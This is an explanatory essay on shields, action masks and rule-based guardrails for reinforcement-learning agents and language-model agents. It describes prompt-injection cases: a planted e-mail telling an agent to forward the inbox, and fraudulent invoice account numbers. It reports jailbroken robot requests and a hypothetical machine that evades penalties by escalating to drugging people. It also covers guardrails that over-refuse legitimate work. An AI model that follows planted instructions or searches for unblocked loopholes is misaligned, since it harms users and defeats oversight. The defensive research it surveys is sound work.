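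Substitution makes it less obvious what the agent should learn. Suppose the party robot tries to give wine to a child, and the shield makes it stand still instead. The designer can penalize the robot for the attempt, or she can let it record the outcome of standing still as the outcome of serving wine. In the second case, an unsafe action may become part of the robot's best policy, since the robot never records a bad outcome for it. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training under either method. If someone removed it, the robot might serve wine to children, having tried to do so throughout its training.

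The substitute may also be useless for the agent's task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In a grid world where a robot had to avoid another moving robot, only the agent that submitted three choices and received no penalties for rejected ones found the best route.

They tried shields on four kinds of task. A simulated car without a shield still hit walls at the end of its training. A shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and left its score about the same. Agents for the water tank reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. A shielded agent wastes less time on actions that end badly, and it can learn about several rejected actions in a single step.

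Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that nothing could prevent afterwards. This guarantee is relative to the designer's model, so if the model allows flows that the real tank never has, the shield will block safe actions.

### Masks that use the bolt's own facts

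Varricchione and colleagues combined blocking with the restraining bolt's separate description of the world. In *pure-past action masking*, the designer writes one formula for each action, and the agent may choose the action only when its formula is true. The formulas use the bolt's facts to describe the past. For example, "yesterday φ" means that φ was true at the previous step, "once φ" means that φ is true now or was true earlier, and "φ since ψ" means that ψ was true at some step and φ has been true at every step after that.

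For one guest at the party, the robot may serve when

at guest ∧ [(snack in hand ∧ ¬once served snack) ∨ (drink in hand ∧ ¬once served drink ∧ (¬minor ∨ ¬alcohol))]

To check this, the mask only has to store the previous truth value of each part of each formula, however long the party has lasted. This is enough because "once φ" is true now if φ is true now or if "once φ" was true a step ago, and "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true a step ago.

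This saves a lot of computation. A shield's size can be doubly exponential in the length of its rule. With a mask, the number of true-or-false values added to the agent's input grows only in proportion to the length of the formulas, although the number of possible combinations of those values still grows exponentially. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent trained with a mask can still learn the best policy among those that obey it, provided the mask always leaves at least one action available.

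They also prove that masks can restrict actions in every way that shields can, given the same information. But someone has to find the right formulas. The mask for the water tank allows the valve to open only at 93 liters or below, and the designer has to work out that number herself. A shield suits rules whose consequences are hard to foresee, while a mask suits rules that apply directly to an action, such as not handing wine to a child.

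When they repeated the party experiment, the masked robot learned to complete its four deliveries sooner than the robot with the original bolt, and it earned a higher median reward while learning. It also committed none of the violations that the original bolt allowed during training.

Their other test used a small boat that is supposed to sail clockwise around a track. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for reaching any of four checkpoints in the clockwise direction, so it can collect points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. The ordinary agent learned to do this and made no net progress. The mask restricted when the boat could move in each direction. For instance, it could move west only if the last checkpoint it had passed was the southern or eastern one. The masked agent learned to sail proper laps. A few conditions on movement made up for a badly designed reward, but only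 because the designer knew what the boat should do.

A mask for a list of actions doesn't transfer easily to a robot that chooses a speed or a steering angle, because it has infinitely many possible values to choose from. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey, proposes rescaling the agent's whole range of choices to fit inside the safe range. If only speeds up to 2 meters per second are safe, a robot that selects its top speed moves at 2 meters per second.

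Masking can also work better than substitution. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) describes a test in which an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The masked agents did so safely. An agent whose unsafe actions the shield replaced never reached the goal in ten sample runs, perhaps because the replacements had little to do with reaching it.

The same work suggests that adding a block to a machine only after training may leave it unable to do its task. An agent that learned to control a simulated two-legged walker without a power limit scored slightly higher than a masked agent, but only 0.05 percent of its actions fell within the limit. A shield added afterwards would have to change about 1,999 of every 2,000 actions, so there is little reason to expect the walker to keep walking.

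### How early a shield must brake

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the need to plan ahead with a car heading for a cliff. By the time a sensor detects that the car is falling, it is too late to brake. The same calculation applies to any obstacle. A car travelling at speed v with constant braking b needs a distance of

d = v² ÷ 2b

to stop. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 5 meters per second every second. At 10 meters per second, it needs 100 ÷ 10 = 10 meters. At 20 meters per second, it needs 400 ÷ 10 = 40 meters, so doubling the speed makes the distance four times as long.

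The winning region consists of all the combinations of speed and distance in which the car still has room to stop. A car that is 30 meters from a wall and moving at 20 meters per second is outside this region. It hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Even with full braking, it will hit the wall in two seconds at 10 meters per second.

A real shield has to brake a little sooner because it checks the car only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 meters between checks at the higher speed. A car 41 meters from the wall could still stop, but by the next check it would be 39 meters away and could not. The shield therefore has to brake whenever the car is less than 42 meters away. It also has to keep the car slow enough to stop within the range of its sensors. If they detect obstacles only 30 meters ahead, the car can't safely exceed the square root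 of 2 × 5 × 30, or about 17 meters per second, even on an empty road.

Suppose now that the model overstates the brakes. It assumes 5 meters per second squared, but the road is wet and the true figure is 4. At 20 meters per second, the shield brakes 40 meters before the wall, and the car needs 50. Ignoring the extra margin for the time between checks, the car hits the wall at

v × √(1 − true braking ÷ assumed braking) = 20 × √0.2

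or about 9 meters per second. The brakes were only 20 percent weaker than the model assumed, but the car keeps 45 percent of its speed. Even a 1 percent error would leave it with 10 percent.

The designer can protect against this by assuming weak brakes. If she assumes a deceleration of 3 m/s² when the true figure is 5, the shield acts 67 meters before the wall instead of 40. The car is safe, but it slows down earlier than necessary whenever it approaches a junction or a parked van. This is a loss of capability in the strict sense, because the car loses time on trips that the rule permits.

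The shield in the 2017 construction has another weakness when its model is wrong. It only has to win in environments that fit the model, so the program counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the agent and ends the game. After that, the shield no longer blocks anything. If the car slows by less than the model says is possible, for example, the passengers lose the shield's protection just when they need it. A designer can add a rule for that case, such as a full stop and an alarm, but the construction doesn't provide one.

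### Shields built from data

Designers often don't have a reliable model, so recent work has focused on building shields from measurements. Suppose a car's brakes fail one time in twenty. They are still quite likely to work in all of ten tests. The obvious estimate from those tests is that the probability of failure is zero, and a shield built on that estimate would take no precautions against failure.

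*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate of each probability with a range. The shield uses the worst value in each range. For one probability at 95 percent confidence, the method puts the upper limit on the chance of failure at 31 percent after ten tests with no failures, 3.6 percent after 100 and 0.04 percent after 10,000.

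The rules allow a small chance of a violation, which the shield manages as a budget. If the budget is 1 percent and an action has a 0.4 percent chance of breaking the rule immediately, the agent may take it only if it can keep its later risk to about 0.6 percent. An agent that stays within the budget will provably keep the rule with the required probability, as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

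They compared this with shields built on single estimates in three simulated settings, one of them a version of *Pac-Man*, using between 10 and 20,000 measurements of each action in each state. With small and moderate amounts of data, the shields built on single estimates often missed the required level of safety, although their agents earned a lot of reward. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the program could build one. Their agents earned less at first but came close to the results of a perfect model as the data increased. In one version of *Pac-Man*, the ranges from the smallest samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

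The experiments alone would be weak evidence of safety. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and an agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of episodes has an 86 percent chance of completing all 15 without a violation. Most of the assurance comes from the proof, so it depends on the proof's assumptions. The agents also practiced in a simulator that the experimenters could sample as often as they liked, whereas a carmaker can't easily test its brakes 10,000 times in every combination of speed and weather.

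Another approach is to start with a small set of safe states and enlarge it. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the shield filters the actions of any learning algorithm. The agent gathers data inside the current set, and a program uses it to propose a larger set. The larger set replaces the current one only if it passes a test on separate data. The agent gains freedom gradually, but the method needs a safe set to start from.

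Results on learning speed agree with the earlier ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. Agents with shields that allowed a risk of 0.01 or 0.001 reached high rewards early, with few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, which anyone looking only at its reward could have missed.

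These settings are all small, and size is still the main practical obstacle. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that a program can build shields more efficiently by dividing the problem into parts and solving them in parallel, but concludes that shielding still needs to scale better. The designer can also make the model smaller by leaving out whatever the rule doesn't depend on. A household robot may have millions of states, but a rule about wine and children involves only a few facts about each guest.

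### Rules that nobody can enforce by stopping

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred B. Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a machine run and stop it can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Never serve alcohol to a minor" is a safety property because the rule is broken as soon as the child has the wine. A monitor can enforce it by stopping the robot one step earlier.

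"Eventually finish the task" is not a safety property, because the monitor can never conclude that the robot has broken the rule. If the robot hasn't served everyone by nine o'clock, it could still do so by ten or later. Stopping the robot wouldn't help, since it would then never finish.

The host could add a deadline and require the robot to serve everyone by ten. This is a safety property, because any violation is final at ten. But a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the robot, because the clock will reach ten regardless. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the passing of time is an event the supervisor can't prevent. Schneider's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient for enforcement.

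Some rules can be checked only by comparing different possible runs. Suppose the host wants the robot's behavior to give no hint of which guest is pregnant. If the robot brings that guest juice while everyone else has wine, whether this reveals her pregnancy depends on what it would have brought her if she weren't pregnant. A monitor would have to compare what the robot did with what it would have done in that case.

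A shield that chooses replacement actions can do more than stop a run. For example, it could take over at half past nine and serve the remaining guests. But it would need to be able to find them, fetch the drinks and carry them across the room, so it would in effect duplicate the robot's abilities.

The party formula mixes both kinds of requirement. Every guest must eventually get a drink and a snack, and nobody may get two of either. The mask prevented the robot from serving anyone a second snack but didn't make it serve the first, which the robot did to earn the delivery reward.

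### Choosing between reward, penalty and blocking

Neufeld and colleagues treat shielding and restraining bolts as different ways to make a learning agent respect formal rules. A designer choosing between them can compare what she has to provide for each and what she gets in return.

| | Reward for obeying | Penalty for violating | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | The rule, how to detect its facts, and how much the agent could gain by disobeying | The same, plus a formula for each violation and a size or rank for each penalty | The rule, how to detect its facts before the act, and what leads to a violation |
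| Violations during training | Yes | Yes | None, or no more than the chosen risk |
| Guarantee afterwards | The best policy earns the most total reward, which may involve breaking the rule | With penalties computed from a ranking, the best policy has the fewest discounted violations, in order of rank | The rule holds whatever the agent has learned, if the model and sensors are right |
| "Eventually" rules | Yes | Yes, with a deadline | No |
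| Guidance after a violation | Little, if one formula covers everything | Yes, including duties to repair the damage | None in the basic design |
| Main cost | Tuning the reward, and mistakes while learning | Computing or searching for penalties | Building the model, and permitted actions lost to caution |

Blocking offers the strongest guarantee because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. An agent with a bad policy, or a strong incentive to break the rule, still can't carry out a blocked action. But the guarantee does depend on the accuracy of the model and the sensors. A mask that relies on the camera will get the same guests' ages wrong as a bolt would.

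She can use a different method for each rule. She could block the robot from serving wine to children, penalize it for standing in doorways, and reward it for serving everyone. Blocking is the natural choice for irreversible harm, because even one violation during training is too many. It would be clumsy for doorways, because the robot has to stand in one for a moment every time it changes rooms.

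A penalty also allows for exceptions that nobody wrote down. A robot that detects a fire in a bedroom will go in if the reward for putting it out exceeds the penalty for entering, while a robot that is blocked from entering will stay out unless the host wrote an exception for fire into the rule.

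## Restricting agents built on language models

Instead of training a robot, the host can pay for access to a language model that a company has already trained, connect it to her e-mail, bank account and perhaps a robot, and tell it what she wants in ordinary English. The resulting agent works in a loop. The model reads her request and produces a *tool call*, which names a program and the values to run it with, such as send_money(recipient, amount). Ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished.

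She usually can't retrain the model, so she can't restrict it through rewards or penalties. The agent's actions are also much harder to list. The serving robot could only move, grasp and deliver, but send_money accepts any account number, and a tool for running code can do almost anything a computer can. The model also receives instructions and information in the same form. If an e-mail in her inbox includes an instruction to forward her mail to a stranger, the model may treat the instruction as hers. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

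Someone restricting such an agent can still block its actions, as a shield does. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent affects the outside world only through its tool calls, and that these have a regular structure even though the model's reasoning does not. A program between the model and the tools can check every call without using any information about how the model works, so it is a restraining bolt in the original sense.

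The rules can be simple. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing them, each rule has a triggering event, some conditions and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount is above a threshold, the program asks the user to confirm the payment. Finding a complete set of rules for a machine that may receive any request is much harder. Designers have tried deriving rules from the request itself, a company's written policy, and a robot's map of its surroundings.

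### Permissions taken from the request

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, gives the agent a new list of permissions for each task. A language model writes the list from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. Each permission names a tool and the values it may receive. Before a call runs, a program looks for a rule that forbids it and then for one that allows it, and blocks the call if it finds neither. (Security engineers call such a list a *policy*, which is a different use of the word from the one in reinforcement learning.)

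In one example, a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice has listed in an e-mail. At first the agent may only search for that e-mail. Alice wants a summary of the user's recent mail posted to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent needs permission to read the mail, look up the user's Slack name and send a Slack message. Once the agent has found the name, the list of permitted actions can shrink to allow messages to that name only. One of the recent e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The list does not permit sending e-mail, so the program blocks the call and returns an error message with the reason. The agent then posts the summary as planned. A designer can also have the program end the run or ask the user after a refusal.

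The language model also proposes changes to the list during the task, and by then it may have read the planted instruction too. Progent therefore treats additions and removals differently. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that a list P allows. A new list P′ is a *narrowing* if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise it is an *expansion*. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, the change takes effect at once. If there is one, the change needs approval, so the agent can never gain a permission without it.

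Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack in which an attacker has planted instructions in some of the text the agent reads. For agents using the language model GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second collection, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. They report that the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

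In these experiments, every expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about expansions therefore had no effect, and the 1.0 percent depended on how well the language model wrote the permissions. Fewer attacks succeeded when the software refused all expansions, and none did when a careful person reviewed the permissions. Only 6 percent of the changes were expansions, so that person would have had few questions to answer.

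Permissions can't prevent harm that uses only the calls a task needs. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because an agent that books hotels has to be able to book one.

### Rules taken from a written policy

A request rarely mentions the rules of the organization that runs the agent. For example, an airline may forbid changes to its cheapest tickets, even if a customer asks for one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) converts a policy document into rules once, and a program called a gate then applies the same rules to every request.

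A language model matches each clause of the document with a condition from a fixed vocabulary and with the tools the condition should govern. It does this five times, and the system keeps the matches that appear in a majority of the attempts. The clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the reservation is in basic economy. The gate uses facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the model can't get past it by claiming that the customer has agreed. When the gate refuses an action, it returns an error that names the rule and quotes the clause, and the agent can try something else.

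Some of the first rules contained serious mistakes. The retail policy required the agent to establish each customer's identity at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. Because the blocked tools included the two for looking up identities, the agent could never have identified a customer, and every tool would have stayed blocked. Yu and colleagues wrote a program that finds such mistakes by comparing each rule with the list of tools. When they switched off all the program's checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

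Another mistake passed all of those checks. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the resulting rule forbade sending a request when the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by testing the rules on recorded conversations that had ended well. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests.

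A missing rule is harder to notice. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which a language model wrote AgentSpec rules for robots. The rules raised few false alarms (96 percent precision) but missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught (71 percent recall). *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based checker, recommends treating such rules as a specification that a computer can run, without assuming that they are complete.

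Yu and colleagues' main test used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They measured the share of the agent's changes to the records that broke the policy. For the airline, the gate reduced that share from 66.3 to 2.6 percent, and the share of tasks completed rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent. For the shop, violations fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent, and completed tasks fell from 52.4 to 50.2 percent. Twenty-one of the shop's 40 remaining violations concerned two clauses for which the system had produced no rule.

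Neither change in completed tasks is statistically significant, but there is better evidence that the airline's agent became more consistent. If it succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that it would succeed three times out of three is

C(c, 3) ÷ C(n, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The airline agent's average rose from 23 to 37 percent, which is significant. The test counts a task as failed if the airline's records are wrong at the end, and a forbidden change usually leaves them wrong. The gate therefore prevented some failures as well as violations. The agent made only 116 changes instead of 353, yet completed more tasks.

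Yu and colleagues work for the company that owns the gate, and they have not released its code. Their violation rates also depend on how they interpret the policy. They count a second change as a violation if the customer said "yes" only once. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline's rate without the gate is 36.8 percent, still far above 2.6 percent.

### Rules taken from a robot's map

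An instruction such as "do not harm people" is even harder to turn into something a computer can check. Earlier systems such as the one in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) used temporal logic to restrict robots that run on language models, but engineers had to write the constraints themselves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system in which a second language model writes the constraints while the robot is working.

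The designer writes a few general rules in English and a description of what the robot can do. The second model reads these and the robot's current map, but never the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it. The model then writes formulas about particular places and actions. If a person is standing in region 2, it might write □¬goto(region 2), which forbids the robot to go there. A program converts the formulas into an automaton and uses it to check the robot's plan. The robot carries out the plan if the automaton accepts it, and otherwise receives a plan based on the safety formulas alone.

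In one experiment, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. Nobody was on the map at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a new formula and stopped the robot from approaching.

The experimenters tested seven kinds of harmful behavior, including blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone, with ten wordings of each in three simulated settings. The robot's own language model refused nearly all the plain requests. After another program reworded them to get past the model, the robot carried out 92.3 percent without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2 percent when the attacking program could also see the map and RoboGuard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

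Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the failures came from formulas that were wrong or missing. To write the right formulas in some tests, the second model had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon. When the experimenters stopped it from reasoning step by step before writing formulas, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. The proof assumes that the map is right.

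RoboGuard completed all ten harmless tasks that the experimenters gave the real robot, but ten successes are too few to rule out frequent unnecessary refusals.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

In the table below, "harm" is the share of attacks that succeeded or, for the airline and the shop, the share of changes that broke the policy. For AgentDojo and the robots, the experimenters measured completed tasks when no attack was present.

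| System and test | Harm without it | Harm with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, simulated robot | 92.3% | 2.3% | 100% | 100% |
| RoboGuard, real robot | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent, AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Progent, AgentDojo banking with Gemma | 46.5% | 5.6% | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking with Gemma | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
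| NOMOS, airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, shop | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Yu and colleagues quote the task-completion figures for Progent with GPT-4o from an earlier version of the work. They also tested Progent themselves with Gemma, a smaller model that they could run on their own computers. They had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing Progent with their own gate. With only 16 banking tasks, the difference in completed tasks between the two is not significant.

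A low attack success rate may be due more to the language model than to the bolt. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, only 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 with no restriction at all. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that removes the model's influence. The experimenters assumed that an attacker had taken over the model completely, so they inserted the attacker's tool call into the run themselves. Eighteen of the 609 attacks, about 3 percent, succeeded despite the restriction. Yu and colleagues counted 183 runs in which the agent actually tried to use the attacker's account or password, and the gate refused the attempts in all of them.

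### Paying an invoice

Suppose the caterer e-mails the host an invoice for $480, and she tells her agent to pay it. The checking program lets the agent search her inbox and open the invoice, because neither action moves money. The agent finds the amount and an account number in the invoice, then produces the call send_money(caterer's account, 480).

Under the banking rules that Yu and colleagues tested, the agent may pay a recipient only if the user has identified the recipient in the conversation or the account's history includes them. The payment therefore goes through if the host has paid this caterer before, but if this is the first invoice, the gate blocks it because the account number appears only in the e-mail. The agent reads the reason and can ask the host for the number. Once she types it in from her contract, the gate allows the same call.

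The gate couldn't avoid the refusal by examining the call more closely, because if a fraudster had sent the invoice, the agent would have produced a call of the same form, with an account number it had found in an e-mail.

AgentDojo includes almost the same task, with a bill stored as a file. The gate refused every payment to the attacker in that task, but it also refused the legitimate payment, because that account number was also only in the file. A list of permissions taken from the request "Pay the invoice" has to either allow any recipient or block the payment, because the request contains no account number. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent, 12 of the 16 successful attacks on the banking tasks occurred when the user had asked the agent to pay the bill in the file or to pay another one "like last month".

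The gate's rule also fails to prevent some mistakes. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent money to someone in the account's history whom the user had not asked it to pay. The rule doesn't compare the amount with what the host agreed to, either. She could add a list of suppliers, with an account number and a maximum payment for each, and have the agent ask her about anything else.

If she gets 40 invoices a month and five are from new suppliers, she has to answer about five questions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so having her approve all 40 might not be safer, even if it feels safer to her.

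### Giving up generality for a guarantee

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer dependable guarantees against prompt injection while they rely on the current kind of language model. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or use a second model to detect them, but both methods sometimes fail, and an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious e-mail has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

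They argue that to get a guarantee, a designer has to arrange the system so that untrusted text can't trigger any action with harmful consequences once the agent has read it. But some users want outside text to determine what the agent does. An agent with the guarantee can't carry out a request like "Do what Alice's e-mail asks" if the e-mail asks for anything consequential.

They describe six designs that give up different amounts of generality:

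| Design | How it works | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Any task that is not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | Choosing the next step from what it has read |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
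| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text but has no tools | Plans that depend on the text itself |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program, which then runs on the outside data | Steps that the program doesn't provide for |
| Context minimization | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that need the original wording |

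One of the paper's examples of map-reduce is an agent that finds this month's invoices among many files and e-mails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still end up in the e-mail, but it can't make the agent send other files to a stranger.

These designs don't fully protect the payment to the caterer. With a fixed plan, the agent commits to reading the invoice and then calling send_money once. Nothing in the invoice can add a second payment, but the invoice still supplies the account number for the first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that outside text can influence the values in a planned call, so the host also needs a rule about recipients.

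Debenedetti and colleagues used the code-then-execute design in a system called CaMeL. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models. In the main configuration, agents completed 77 percent of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84 percent without it. Across six configurations, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 3 to 32 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues' rules about recipients reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by 5 percentage points in travel and 8 in banking, but by 76 in Slack, to 14.3 percent. The loss was smaller in travel and banking because users usually say whom to pay or what to book. A typical Slack request is to summarize an article that Bob has posted and send it to the team, so the agent has to follow a link it found in a message. An attacker would also plant a link in a message, so a rule that blocks the attacker's link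 also blocks Bob's.

One version of the Slack rules mistakenly left some tools unguarded. The agent completed 57.1 percent of tasks under that version, but 15 of 105 attacks got through, while the corrected version stopped them all. *ActGov* (2026) describes a newer set of tests as particularly hard for defenses of this kind, because agents often have to find the right targets in outside text that also contains malicious instructions.

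The argument applies only when the agent reads text that an attacker could have written, so the airline results aren't a counterexample. The gate reduced violations there without reducing completed tasks, but the airline's rules depend on its own records and the customer's messages, and nobody had planted instructions in either. Progent with GPT-4o lost only about three points, but it isn't a counterexample either, because it still let 1 percent of attacks succeed.

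The figures therefore support a narrower version of the argument. A guarantee rules out few tasks when the user or a trusted record determines each important action, but many when the agent has to discover what to act on. Asking a person to approve the discovered targets can recover some of the lost tasks, but it makes the agent less autonomous.

### Refusing harmless requests

A program that reduces attacks is of little use if it also refuses most harmless calls. In *What Can Be Enforced* (2026), a small language model judged each call that an agent proposed on the AgentDojo benchmark. It reduced successful attacks, but only by blocking 78 percent of all calls, including 91 percent of banking calls. A somewhat larger judge blocked fewer calls and had no detectable effect on attacks overall.

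Refusing harmless requests makes an agent less capable, and the Slack result is among the largest recent measurements of this loss. With the gate, the agent failed more than four-fifths of the tasks it could complete without it, all of them ordinary requests with no attack present. The eight-point loss in banking is much less certain. With only 16 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 2.

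An agent can still complete a task after a call is refused. When Yu and colleagues applied the airline rules to old conversations that had ended well, the rules would have refused five of six bookings, mostly because the agent had not asked for a separate confirmation. With the gate running, the agent could ask the customer and try again. Counting only refused calls would overstate how often the rules prevent the agent from completing a task, so a designer also needs to count completed tasks.

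She also needs an independent way to tell which refusals are mistakes. The airline lets customers with basic economy tickets move to a better cabin on the same flights, but the gate's rule blocked every use of the tool that makes such changes. Yu and colleagues had written a separate set of rules by hand to check the gate, but it contained the same error, and the two sets agreed on all 228 refusals compared. The mistake was discovered only after a language model reviewed a sample of the refusals against the full policy and the experimenters checked its objections.

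Users often can't correct a rule that refuses too much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of these systems, found that ordinary users mostly write their rules in plain language and rely on the model to follow them. Programmers and administrators write the rules that separate software enforces, but they may not fix a faulty rule either. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which draws on field tests of automatically written rules, warns that developers switch the protection off when the rules are too restrictive.

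## Whether a restriction holds as the machine becomes more capable

People may not notice a gap in a rule until the machine finds it, though they soon notice a rule that blocks harmless requests, because it gets in their way. A more capable machine is likely to find more gaps, so a company that gives its agent a better language model every year can't assume that last year's rules will restrain the new one.

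### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose the manufacturer rewards the party robot for every glass someone empties, and the host adds a large penalty for handing wine to a child. A simple robot that can only carry a glass to a guest will stop serving wine to children. A more capable robot might leave the glass on a low table next to a girl, or ask her cousin to pass it to her. It earns the reward without the penalty, because it has not handed wine to a child. If the host penalizes both of these actions, the robot may top up a glass that the girl's mother has left within reach.

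Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, called this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, describes a machine whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. When its programmers give it more computing power, it begins planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for any event in which it administers heroin. When it becomes a little smarter, it turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a new drug that the programmers haven't listed. They penalize every kind of forced drugging by the machine, so it plans to build a separate device to drug people, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to harmless tasks, such as helping landladies take out the garbage, and seems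 safe until it learns how to alter brains directly.

In symbols, let Uᵢ be the machine's scoring rule in round i and Xᵢ the plan with the highest score. The programmers dislike Xᵢ and add a penalty Pᵢ to exclude it, so the new rule is

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is negative for the plans they had in mind and zero for everything else. Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 99 and telling jokes 40. The penalty reduces heroin's score to 0. While the machine has no way to get cocaine, its best plan is to tell jokes. Once it has a way, its best plan is cocaine. The penalty removed one plan but left the reasons for that plan's high score, and a similar plan will usually score well for the same reasons.

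During the period of joke-telling, the penalty works for the current version of the machine, which can easily mislead the programmers. The machine would behave the same way whether the penalty covered every bad plan or only those the machine could find at the time. Good behavior after a correction is therefore weak evidence about how a more capable version would behave.

Arbital lists three conditions for the problem. The machine must be searching for anything that serves its goal, its surroundings must offer too many options for anyone to list, and its designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids a program to play in the center can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent to the center.

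Neufeld and colleagues tested their penalties in *Pac-Man*, which is closer to tic-tac-toe than to a house. The game records when the agent eats a ghost, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by doing something almost the same. The low violation rate under the vegan norm is therefore poor evidence about how a penalty would work on a robot that can rearrange the furniture.

People behave similarly when they expect no punishment for obeying only the letter of a law. After a government bans a profitable scheme, businesses often switch to a slightly different one that barely complies.

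A commenter on the article, identified only as Paul, accepts the reasoning but questions how much it matters. He expects sensible designers to avoid any machine that maximizes an explicit score minus penalties for whatever has gone wrong so far, because that design looks hopeless for many other reasons. The reply is that advanced machines of other designs will probably also end up searching many plans for the best one by some measure. Neither side offers a way to test its prediction about future machines. But the normative restraining bolt is exactly a score minus penalties, so a designer who attaches one to a very capable machine faces the problem whichever side is right.

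### How gaps add up

Suppose the people who write the rules cover each route to a forbidden result with probability 0.99, and that covering one route has no effect on the chance of covering another. The chance that they cover all of n routes is then

0.99ⁿ

which is 0.90 for 10 routes, 0.37 for 100 and 0.007 for 500. With 500 routes, they should expect to leave five gaps. To get back to a 0.90 chance of leaving none, they could miss only about one route in 4,700.

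A gap in a restriction does no harm if the machine never finds it. Suppose that there are 500 possible routes around a restriction, that each is left unblocked with probability 0.01, and that a weak machine finds each with probability 0.1, all independently. A given route then causes trouble with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the chance that none does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Under the same restriction, the chance for a machine that finds every route is only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

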